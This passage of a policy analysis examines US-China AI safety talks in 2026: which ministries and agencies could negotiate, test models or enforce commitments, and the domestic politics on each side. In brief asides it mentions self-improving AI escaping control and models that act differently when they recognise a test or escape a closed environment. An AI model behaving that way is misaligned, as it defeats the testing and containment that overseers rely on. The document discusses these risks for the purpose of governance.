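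But prominent Chinese scientists and executives take advanced AI more seriously than that rating suggests. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, publicly warned that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) reports that the heads of two leading Chinese developers, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, have publicly discussed human-level AI. Xi also devoted one of the four parts of a July 2026 speech in Shanghai to AI safety.

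The American half needs qualifying too, because the US also has a limited policy of spreading AI. Company leaders do talk about a race to superhuman AI, and Trump has adopted the term "super intelligence". But the June order, which uses the phrase "global AI dominance", also calls for faster adoption of AI across government and industry. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

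Some Americans, including Remler, suspect that China cares more about the most advanced AI than its stated aims suggest. That suspicion grew in 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Xiao recalls that the model was close enough to the American frontier to shock Silicon Valley. But Kimi K3 is weak evidence that China is secretly racing to build the most advanced AI, because a country that wants AI in every factory would also want good models.

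China is also suspected of writing about AI safety mainly to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer agree that its safety rhetoric had been mostly symbolic, but they think TC260's framework was different. The first version had already led to Chinese technical standards, and TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly. At the UN, China instead promoted a vaguer plan for spreading AI.

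The contrast between racing and spreading describes the two countries' emphasis in 2025 fairly well. It fits less well at the end of 2026, when China's main standards committee worries about recursive self-improvement. It also leaves out a belief that may motivate both governments, that whoever leads in AI will take most of the rewards.

### Who should write the rules?

China still prefers to work through the United Nations, as it said in Geneva. Version 2.0 of the framework called for rules through the UN, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 3.0 gives a leading role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and which opened in Shanghai in 2026.

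The Chinese case for these forums is partly about fairness. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that a few technological powers should not govern AI alone, and that poorer countries must take part. According to AI Safety in China, she also says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules defined by the United States, and warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"; Su and Jia, 2025) supports a wide forum for a different reason, arguing that treating AI like nuclear weapons, and today's rivalry like the Cold War, leads people to overlook how the technologies differ and how much other countries matter.

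China's interests also favour this approach. Most UN members build no frontier models and want better access to AI, so China can expect them to support its complaint about export controls. An organisation based in Shanghai would give China even more influence. Geopolitechs expected the new body to represent "China and its allies", and some in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain.

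The Trump administration rejects global control of AI, as Kratsios's warning about the new dialogue and the American request to the G20 show. This is partly self-interest, since the leader in a technology has the most to lose from limits that other countries write. But the objection is also one of principle. In his order, Trump declined to make American companies obtain a licence for a new model, and a government that won't impose such a rule at home has little reason to accept it from an international body. The breadth of *anquan* is another reason for caution, because a global regime for AI "safety" could endorse censorship.

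This dispute has done more to block worldwide rules than to prevent a deal between the two countries. China has agreed to bilateral talks under both Biden and Trump while continuing to promote the UN. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests combining the two approaches by making the understanding on human control of nuclear weapons more detailed and extending it to other nuclear powers and UN bodies, according to AI Safety in China.

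### Words, priorities or interests?

The two lists match best on cyberattacks. Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is close to what Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended, and Xiao considers this the most promising place to begin. Yet the two governments have published no rule on it, which suggests that vocabulary is not the main obstacle to agreement.

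Conflicting interests explain that failure better. American officials accuse China of hacking US infrastructure, so cyberattacks are an awkward subject for cooperation. Asia Society explains that the United States classifies its threshold for a dangerous model because publishing it could reveal how the country attacks and defends computer networks. American negotiators can't easily propose that threshold as a shared limit. Asia Society sees better prospects for talks on nuclear, biological and chemical risks, because neither government wants third parties to gain the relevant capabilities.

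Different priorities explain more of the disagreement over loss of control. The Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed the risk in Geneva, but TC260 now treats it as serious, while the main American order does not mention it. Neither government would have to give up anything vital to put it on the agenda, and new evidence could change either government's view.

Agreeing on definitions could not settle the dispute over export controls, because the two governments' interests conflict. Both understand what the controls do. China calls them a danger to *anquan*, the United States calls them a protection for national security, and each description is accurate from that government's position.

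Wording will matter more once officials begin drafting an agreement, particularly if they need to decide which tests a model must pass or which failures to report. Even then, they can often avoid broad terms such as "AI safety", as Biden and Xi did in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

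## Who can negotiate on AI for China?

An agreement on frontier models would involve several parts of the Chinese government, and only Xi Jinping could commit all of them. The trade negotiator, He Lifeng, does not oversee the regulator that clears AI services for release. That regulator is poorly equipped to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the researchers best able to make that judgment are at institutes with no power over companies.

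Asia Society describes an expertise–authority gap, in which the bodies able to test AI models are not the ones with power over them. It finds a version of this gap in both Washington and Beijing, and argues that this is why support from the two presidents can produce a channel for talks but little else. The argument is harder to apply to China than to most countries, because Xi has unusual power to make ministries work together.

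### What each ministry could offer

No Chinese ministry is in charge of frontier AI, though at least eight have some responsibility for it. None has published an offer to the United States, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from each body's ordinary powers.

| Body | Main job in AI | What it could promise | What it could deliver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Represents China in AI diplomacy | Principles and shared wording | More meetings |
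| Commerce ministry | Trade talks; China's own export controls | Trade concessions alongside AI talks | Some trade measures |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates content, algorithms and AI services | A new check before a service launches | An order to companies, but no expert test |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | A shared technical standard | A standard, and tests by affiliated institutes |
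| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, investment, data centres | Safety conditions on projects it supports | Those conditions |
| Science ministry | Research policy and funding | Parallel research on safety | Money for research |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and network security | Action against criminals who use AI | Investigations inside China |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state security | Probably nothing in public | Threat assessments for the leadership |

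The foreign ministry is the most visible of these and among the weakest. Its Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, appears in the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). But according to Asia Society, the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the ministries that manage AI, and relies on outside experts, notably Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Officials from other ministries also speak for China abroad. A vice-minister of science, Chen Jiachang, spoke at a UN meeting on AI in May 2026, as reported in Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

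The commerce ministry has more to bargain with, since it runs China's export controls and can offer or withhold trade concessions. But the planning commission can overrule it in sensitive cases. He Lifeng ranks above both bodies as a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials. He oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States, and his network still has influence inside the planning commission, but this does not put him in charge of AI developers.

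The CAC has the most direct power over those developers. Companies must register generative AI services with it, and developers of the underlying large models must also go through a security assessment. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why the CAC has mostly used its binding rules to control political content.

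The economic bodies could most easily promise things they already want to do, such as writing standards or funding research. Promising to slow down would be much harder, since their main task is to help Chinese industry grow. One senior official at the planning commission, Huang Ru, is a microelectronics scientist who reportedly runs an AI office attached to a leadership group on semiconductors. But the commission works mainly on data centres, chips and industrial policy, and has little to do with model safety.

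The two governments' lists of risks overlap most on cyberattacks, but on that issue China's security ministries matter more than any of the bodies likely to send a negotiator. The Ministry of Public Security could plausibly help to catch criminals who use AI to break into banks. Washington would also want a promise about hacking by the Chinese state, but no diplomat or trade official could ensure that China kept it. The People's Liberation Army reports through a separate chain of command and is even further removed from the civilian talks.

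### The party leaders above them

The Communist Party coordinates ministries through commissions, in which senior leaders set policy for a whole field, but responsibility for AI is divided among these commissions too. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees the CAC. One of its members is Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who also serves on the Central National Security Commission. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, helps to run state technology programmes through the Central Science and Technology Commission and formally oversees the planning commission. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing is responsible for industry.

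Four senior leaders, including He Lifeng on trade, are each responsible for some AI issues, and only Xi's office oversees them all. Asia Society describes the system as "fragmented by design", because Xi has balanced his lieutenants' portfolios since the 2022 party congress and has not put any one of them in charge of AI.

This is why it mattered who would lead the Chinese side, a subject of speculation in 2026. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai. In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cited a source who named He Lifeng as the likely leader and Ding as an alternative. Cai could have spoken for the regulator, and Ding for science and planning. He Lifeng, who got the job, was the natural counterpart to the American treasury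 secretary, but he has the weakest connection to AI models of the three.

### The people who can test a model

China has institutions that test AI models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers, published a framework for managing extreme risks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has relevant skills, but the US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which would make it an awkward partner for an American agency. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in 2025 under Zeng Yi, a scientist who has advised the United Nations on AI.

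None of them can stop a company from releasing a model. They also seem to lack some of what they would need to test seriously for dangerous capabilities. Asia Society finds no sign that they have built close ties with China's biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists, or with police channels that would let them test models under classified conditions. Their testers also appear to work inside AI companies less than American government testers do.

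Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders unveiled around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and Tsinghua's governance institute. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Foreigners sometimes treat it as the Chinese counterpart of CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, but CAISI is a government office with a director, a staff and agreements that let it test companies' models.

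If CAISI wanted to compare test results with a Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA could find the right researchers and arrange a meeting. But it could not authorise them to share results on behalf of the Chinese government or bind a company that wasn't present. Its value lies in its people, some of whom have influence in Beijing. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, one of its backers, has signed joint statements with Western scientists on limits that AI should never cross. Asia Society thinks official talks could push China to pick a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give them real powers. The US has done little to encourage this. According to Asia Society, US officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers by mid-2026.

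### A promise to test for biological misuse

Suppose the two governments agreed that no developer would release a frontier model before testing whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. People around the talks have discussed similar ideas. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange pre-release testing practices, and Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a system. China's standards committee, TC260, already lists biological misuse among the risks of AI. Tracing this promise through the Chinese system shows where it could stall.

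He Lifeng would probably negotiate an agreement on AI and biological weapons, because the AI dialogue has so far taken place within his trade talks. The foreign ministry's arms control department would have a fair claim to take part, because it has traditionally dealt with biological weapons. Whoever negotiated the agreement would need the consent of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which would have to enforce it.

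Next, someone would have to define the test and decide what counts as failing. TC260 is the obvious choice, though it has already dropped biological weapons from one draft standard. Checking whether a model gives forbidden answers is easy, but measuring how much it would help someone make a pathogen requires biologists who know which steps most amateurs fail at. The weak ties between China's AI testers and its biosecurity experts would matter most here.

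The Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT could then run the test. Either would need access to an unreleased model, ideally including a version without safeguards, since safeguards can hide some of what a model is capable of. A company might provide this access voluntarily, but neither institute could do much if it refused.

The CAC could add the biological test to its existing security assessment and refuse to register a service whose model failed. This would have an advantage over a purely voluntary system, because the procedure already exists and companies are used to complying with it. Yicai (2026), a Shanghai business news outlet, published notices of newly registered services in both Beijing and Shanghai during the year.

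The fit is imperfect, though, because registration covers services. A developer that uses a new model only within the company, or posts it online for download, may not be offering a service. Almost all of China's leading models can be downloaded this way, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and people who download one can alter it without the developer's knowledge. A biological test would therefore have to take place before the model is published, which could be before registration applies.

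Finally, somebody would have to tell the leadership about a dangerous result. The CAC reports its warnings through the cyberspace commission to Cai Qi, probably quickly. Scientists at a state laboratory might report through the science system to Ding Xuexiang. He Lifeng, who had made China's commitment to the Americans, is in neither reporting line and could be among the last to learn that a company had broken it.

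China has an institution that could plausibly carry out each step, which many countries do not. But no official below Xi is responsible for making all these institutions do their part, or for revising the test when a new kind of model makes it useless.

### Who has attended in 2026?

Public accounts of the 2026 talks name very few Chinese participants. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), the Chinese report on the New York meeting of 20 September, names only He Lifeng, the head of the delegation, on the Chinese side. Chen's source had thought that the science minister, Yin Hejun, might come, but the report does not mention him. Yin had met the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, at a G20 event in the United States around the start of September, and Kratsios called that meeting "great".

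The only Chinese official publicly tied to the first exchange is a trade negotiator. He may well have had experts with him, since delegations often include specialists whom press releases don't mention, and working-level teams stayed in New York for another day. Neither government has announced that anyone from the CAC or a testing institute attended.

China's ministries have also been unclear about which of them is responsible for the dialogue. The foreign ministry led the Chinese team in Geneva in 2024 and announced the new dialogue in May 2026. By 24 September, the commerce ministry was speaking for the dialogue and said follow-up would continue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Two weeks later, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue created at the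 Washington summit would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to China's "competent department" without naming it, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported.

That answer may only mean that the foreign ministry had handed the matter to the commerce ministry and was observing protocol. Or Beijing may not have decided who would run the dialogue, although the next session was due the following month.

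### Is divided authority a real obstacle?

Divided authority has not stopped China from holding talks or agreeing to simple things, and Beijing can evidently bring its ministries together when it wants to. In May 2025 China held an AI dialogue with Britain, which Sun Xiaobo co-chaired as head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. Officials from the planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the CAC took part, according to the foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Much the same group had gone to Geneva a year earlier.

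He Lifeng also seems to have had enough authority to agree to September's results. Bessent told CNBC that he and He Lifeng had agreed in New York to set up a formal dialogue, with an emergency line for AI incidents, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. If Bessent's account is right, a trade official accepted an AI proposal days before the presidents met. Xi had presumably approved it in advance, but negotiators in a centralised system are expected to get such approval.

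However, these successes demanded little of the ministries. A dialogue requires officials to attend, and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons concerned a single decision within one chain of command. A testing promise would require regulators, scientists and companies to work together for years after the summit. Xi can order them to do so, but an order cannot quickly create expertise or determine where a committee should set a threshold. Companies can also delay. In 2023 China set up a National Data Administration, whose tasks include breaking up large technology firms' private stores of data, and Asia Society reports that early attempts even to list that data met resistance.

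There is better evidence that fragmentation slows talks down. The Standard's *US China to hold AI talks in September sources say* reported that in July Beijing had not yet decided which ministries to send. The list of participants was still changing in early September, only weeks before the meeting. Bessent had said in May that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin. China was not solely responsible for the delay, because the American side was uncertain too. On 4 September, a US Treasury spokesperson was still saying that the two governments "may meet in October".

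The confusion may also suit Beijing, because if the government is unsure whether it wants limits on its models, it can put off the question while it decides which ministry should discuss them. According to analysts in The Standard, China's priorities for the talks included how Washington would control the release of future American models and whether it would restrict Chinese open ones. Both concern American conduct, so China could pursue them without working out what it would promise in return. Cai Cuihong also warned that China would not accept American-defined frameworks for reviewing technology, an objection of principle that would remain even if the bureaucracy were better organized.

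Chen reports, however, that Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts in preparatory meetings that the AI talks were important, and that they regarded the talks as a major result of the Washington summit. This would be odd if Beijing were stalling, though a government can want the prestige of a dialogue without wanting its obligations. Around the same time, the CAC publicly warned of extreme risks from loss of control, while China signed an American-backed G20 text that discourages rules written specifically for AI. Different ministries may have been following different policies, or Beijing may have seen the G20 text as a courtesy that would change nothing at home.

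Fragmentation therefore seems to be one reason agreements come slowly and have little substance, but it would not explain well why there were none. It is also partly Xi's choice. He divided the portfolios, and he could name one leader for frontier AI and give one laboratory the power to demand models for testing. He had not visibly done so by December 2026, which suggests that he still put other aims first, such as economic growth or keeping any one lieutenant from controlling such an important field.

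Some kinds of cooperation would not have to wait for him to do it. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts, in which neither side bargains or makes its own precautions depend on the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has suggested suitable topics, including how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how to build a closed environment that a model can't escape, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chinese researchers with no power over companies could discuss these, as long as they had what Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a "green light from the top". Such an exchange would make both countries better at testing, but would leave each free to release whatever models it liked.

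## Who can negotiate on AI for the United States?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks, but he does not oversee the testing of AI models and has no general power to stop a company from releasing one. Asia Society finds that the US government has almost no powers specific to frontier models, such as a right to inspect one or block its release. China's regulator can at least refuse to register an AI service.

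### What each agency knows and controls

The expertise–authority gap exists in Washington too, though the pieces lie in different places.

| Body | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | The financial system and its exposure to cyberattacks | Trade talks with China; a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws |
| State Department | Arms control, deterrence, how crises escalate | Diplomacy, but no AI developer |
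| Commerce Department | Technology trade and standards | Export controls on chips and, since June 2026, on some models |
| CAISI, within Commerce | How to test frontier models | Its own tests, with each developer's consent |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Hacking, and defence against it | Which models count as "covered" under the June 2026 order |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defence of civilian networks | Directives to civilian federal agencies |
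| Office of the National Cyber Director | Cyber policy across government | Coordination |
| Energy Department's nuclear security agency and laboratories | Whether a model reveals nuclear or radiological weapons knowledge | Their own classified tests |
| White House science office | Research and the promotion of AI | Advice to the president |

The US government would also struggle to carry out the promise to test models for biological misuse. CAISI has the best testers, but it could examine only the models that companies chose to hand over. The NSA's power to designate models covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at biology would fall outside the June order. Nobody is responsible for deciding what result counts as a failure. If a company released the model anyway, Commerce might use export controls, but those restrict who may use a model and don't require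 anyone to test it.

Several of the best-qualified bodies would be awkward choices for talks with Chinese officials. Asia Society doubts that the NSA, as an intelligence agency, belongs in the first rounds. CAISI evaluates Chinese models as well as American ones, which ties it to assessments that have sometimes become political. The Energy Department may be an easier fit. Its nuclear specialists have worked with Anthropic on software meant to catch dangerous nuclear requests, and they share the method with other developers through an industry group, so they can already discuss part of their work outside classified settings.

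American officials talk to the press about their disagreements far more than Chinese officials do. Washington may therefore seem more divided than Beijing only because its disputes are better reported.

### How the Treasury came to lead

Trump had already put Bessent in charge of trade negotiations with China, and the AI dialogue grew out of them. Bessent was also involved in AI policy at home. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, he worried about what a model so good at hacking could do to the financial system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators trusted him as "a sober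 actor".

These are good reasons to trust a negotiator, but they don't give the Treasury staff who can test AI models. The department has rarely had a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate everyone who wants to be involved.

One of those people was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had also sought to lead on frontier models. By June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not responded urgently enough. This account comes from unnamed sources, and a White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. But the administration had more than one centre of AI policy from the start. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos included Cairncross,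 Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Lutnick's export control chief and two senior White House aides.

### The order of June 2026

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, twelve days after pulling an earlier draft. The draft would reportedly have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), Trump reportedly feared that it would hold American companies back against Chinese models. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, and the final text allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's comparison of the two versions, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

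In the White House text of his order, Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and gave them 60 days to produce the classified hacking test and the voluntary framework for early access. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold. The three bodies only have to consult Commerce, and the order does not mention CAISI.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner's critique for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that in mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would matter to the talks because two groups of testers learn most about each other's methods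 by trying them on the same model.

### A testing centre without a permanent head

CAISI ought to be the natural partner for Chinese testers, but it has had a bad year. Even so, in May it reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, in addition to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

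By then CAISI had already lost a director. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) first reported that Burns would leave CAISI altogether, then withdrew that claim. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In early November the head of CAISI's parent institute was still also serving as its acting director (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

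In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the agencies put Trump's order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal. Members of Congress began asking about the pause in August, and it had not ended by November. The pause also hurts the talks, because Chinese testers could learn from published reports what the Americans measure and how, without negotiations. Now they would have to learn it through a government channel that has no announced technical staff.

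CAISI also has a new name and, in practice, new bosses. On 29 September Trump ordered that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, gives two explanations. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce, while a Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the centre.

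Critics of the move told the Associated Press that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others expected that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. The move might also help the China talks by putting testers closer to people with authority. But CAISI's current duties are not written into law, as Transformer notes, so another reshuffle could quickly undo the arrangement.

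### Promises about other people's models

Private companies own the leading American AI models, so in most conceivable agreements the US government would be making promises about how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would behave. A missile treaty, by contrast, covers weapons that a government owns and can count.

Those companies are cooperative for now. OpenAI said within days of the June order that it would comply, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Lawfare suggests that the companies welcomed the framework because its terms did not exist yet, so doing so committed them to little. Just Security makes the more basic objection that a voluntary system can't bind a developer who doesn't want to be bound, which is presumably the kind of developer a Chinese negotiator would ask about.

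The government had more leverage than the order suggests. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The stated concern was that foreign adversaries could get around Fable's safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a wider release. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system that Congress has not explicitly authorized.

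That leverage is a weak basis for an international promise. Officials can use it to keep a model from the public, but a promise to test models or report accidents would require companies to do something. It also depends on whether whoever is in office chooses to use it, and a lasting duty on companies would probably need a law. But American negotiators can no longer claim very convincingly that the companies are beyond the government's reach, because their Chinese counterparts saw two leading models disappear from public use in June.

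### Clayton's task force

In late September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will monitor them. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal work on AI. The force answers to Trump and Wiles, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members.

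This is the closest Washington has come to putting one official below the president in charge of frontier AI. Asia Society had hoped for a new White House AI chief who could draw on expertise and authority across the agencies, and Clayton may become that person. The Force has also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If companies comply, the government will be better able to use the incident channel with China, since it can't tell China about an accident that a company has kept secret.

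But Trump gave the Force the job of keeping America in the lead, and the White House wants it to prevent too much regulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Its 120-day deadline for reporting on AI's risks and opportunities falls in February 2027, well after the Miami summit. In November, Bessent was still the one speaking publicly for the China talks. His seat on Clayton's task force should help, but Clayton now coordinates AI policy at home while Bessent negotiates about it abroad.

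### What the president says and what the Treasury proposes

Two days after Bessent proposed the incident notifications in New York, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, in the post about leaving AI exactly where it was, he also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). The White House announced the incident channel the next day.

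Something similar but milder happened in November, when Bessent also spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" in his speech about exchanging testing practices. The Straits Times reported this alongside Trump's September remark that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Roytburg takes the September episode as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy are not fully consistent, but they may be more consistent than they seem. Warning China about an accident or comparing notes on testing restricts no American company, and Trump objects to rules that would. On that reading, Bessent is free to propose anything that doesn't restrict American developers, which fairly describes what the 2026 talks have produced. A proposal with a real limit would be harder, because Chinese officials cannot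 tell from the record whether Trump would support it, and Bessent may not know either.

### The officials who left

When the administration changed in 2025, the government lost people and channels it had only just begun to use. The State Department post held by Seth Center, who had helped lead the Geneva delegation, ended with the transition, as did the Geneva channel. In February 2025 the administration reportedly planned to dismiss about 500 probationary staff at NIST, with significant cuts to its AI Safety Institute, according to Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025). The AI Safety Institute survived and was renamed CAISI.

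Asia Society thinks the Geneva channel lapsed mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, rather than a body with technical skill and authority over models. The AI Safety Institute gives this some support, since it had technical staff and outlasted the transition. But Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, so he would probably have dropped Biden's AI dialogue no matter who staffed it.

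Turnover continued in 2026 under the same president. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, stepped down in March when he reached the 130-day limit on his temporary appointment. His colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, also planned to leave at some point. Such departures give Chinese officials another reason to wonder who would still be in office to carry out an American commitment.

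### Could the president simply overrule the agencies?

Divided agencies do not prevent the United States from agreeing to something simple, because a president who wants an agreement can overrule them. Trump has shown that he can move quickly. He pulled the draft order in May and signed a weaker one within two weeks. His White House removed a CAISI director in four days. Bessent's notification proposal became a joint announcement in less than a week, despite his reported rivalry with Cairncross.

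None of these decisions limited American developers for the sake of a deal with China, and the change to the June order left them less constrained. Trump may well be able to push such a limit through, but there is no public sign that he has tried. He also did not keep every department's actions in line with his diplomacy. Commerce tightened its chip export rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Perhaps nobody coordinated the rules with the summit, or perhaps Trump was content for the change to go ahead.

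Presidential orders also have limits. Trump could promise Xi in Miami that every American frontier model would be tested for biological risks before release. CAISI would then probably do most of the testing, and Congress would have to approve a larger budget for it. The administration could appoint a permanent CAISI director without Congress, but as of early November, almost six months after the Beijing summit, it had not done so.

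## How far does US domestic politics allow engagement with China on AI?

A US president is politically free to talk to China about AI, but offering China easier access to advanced chips would be politically damaging. Congress has made no serious attempt to stop the AI dialogue. It has also passed no law that would let the government hold American developers to an international promise, and the lack of such a law may limit negotiators more than any hostility to China does.

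### Talking, selling chips and regulating companies

Members of Congress may object to talking with China about AI, to selling it chips, or to new limits on American AI companies. Many hold one of these views without the others, but accounts of Congress's "hawkishness" often treat them as a single position.

On 23 September, just before Xi's state visit, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, at a news conference to demand tighter chip controls. She said Congress should set AI export policy by law rather than leave it to the administration's talks with China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The same day, she and 16 other Democratic senators also wrote to Trump to ask for an AI safety agreement with Xi.

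Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led that letter, and its other signatories included Maria Cantwell and Tammy Duckworth. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, with technical means of checking compliance. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, and compared the task to nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union. The letter's text, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, supports the planned dialogue and urges Trump to hold it "at the highest level".

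Five days earlier, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 other House Democrats had written to the administration asking for shared red lines, a crisis channel, action to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties, and contact between the two countries' researchers, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). Within a week of the letter, the two governments had announced an incident channel, although Bessent may well have planned his proposal before the letter arrived.

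No Republican signed either letter. This is weak evidence that Republicans oppose the talks, since a Republican president was already pursuing them and such letters are partly a way for the other party to pressure him. Republicans were more openly hostile to engagement under Biden. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on competition with China, and nine other Republicans urged the State Department not to renew a 1979 science agreement with Beijing. Trump may therefore have more freedom to talk to China than a Democratic president would.

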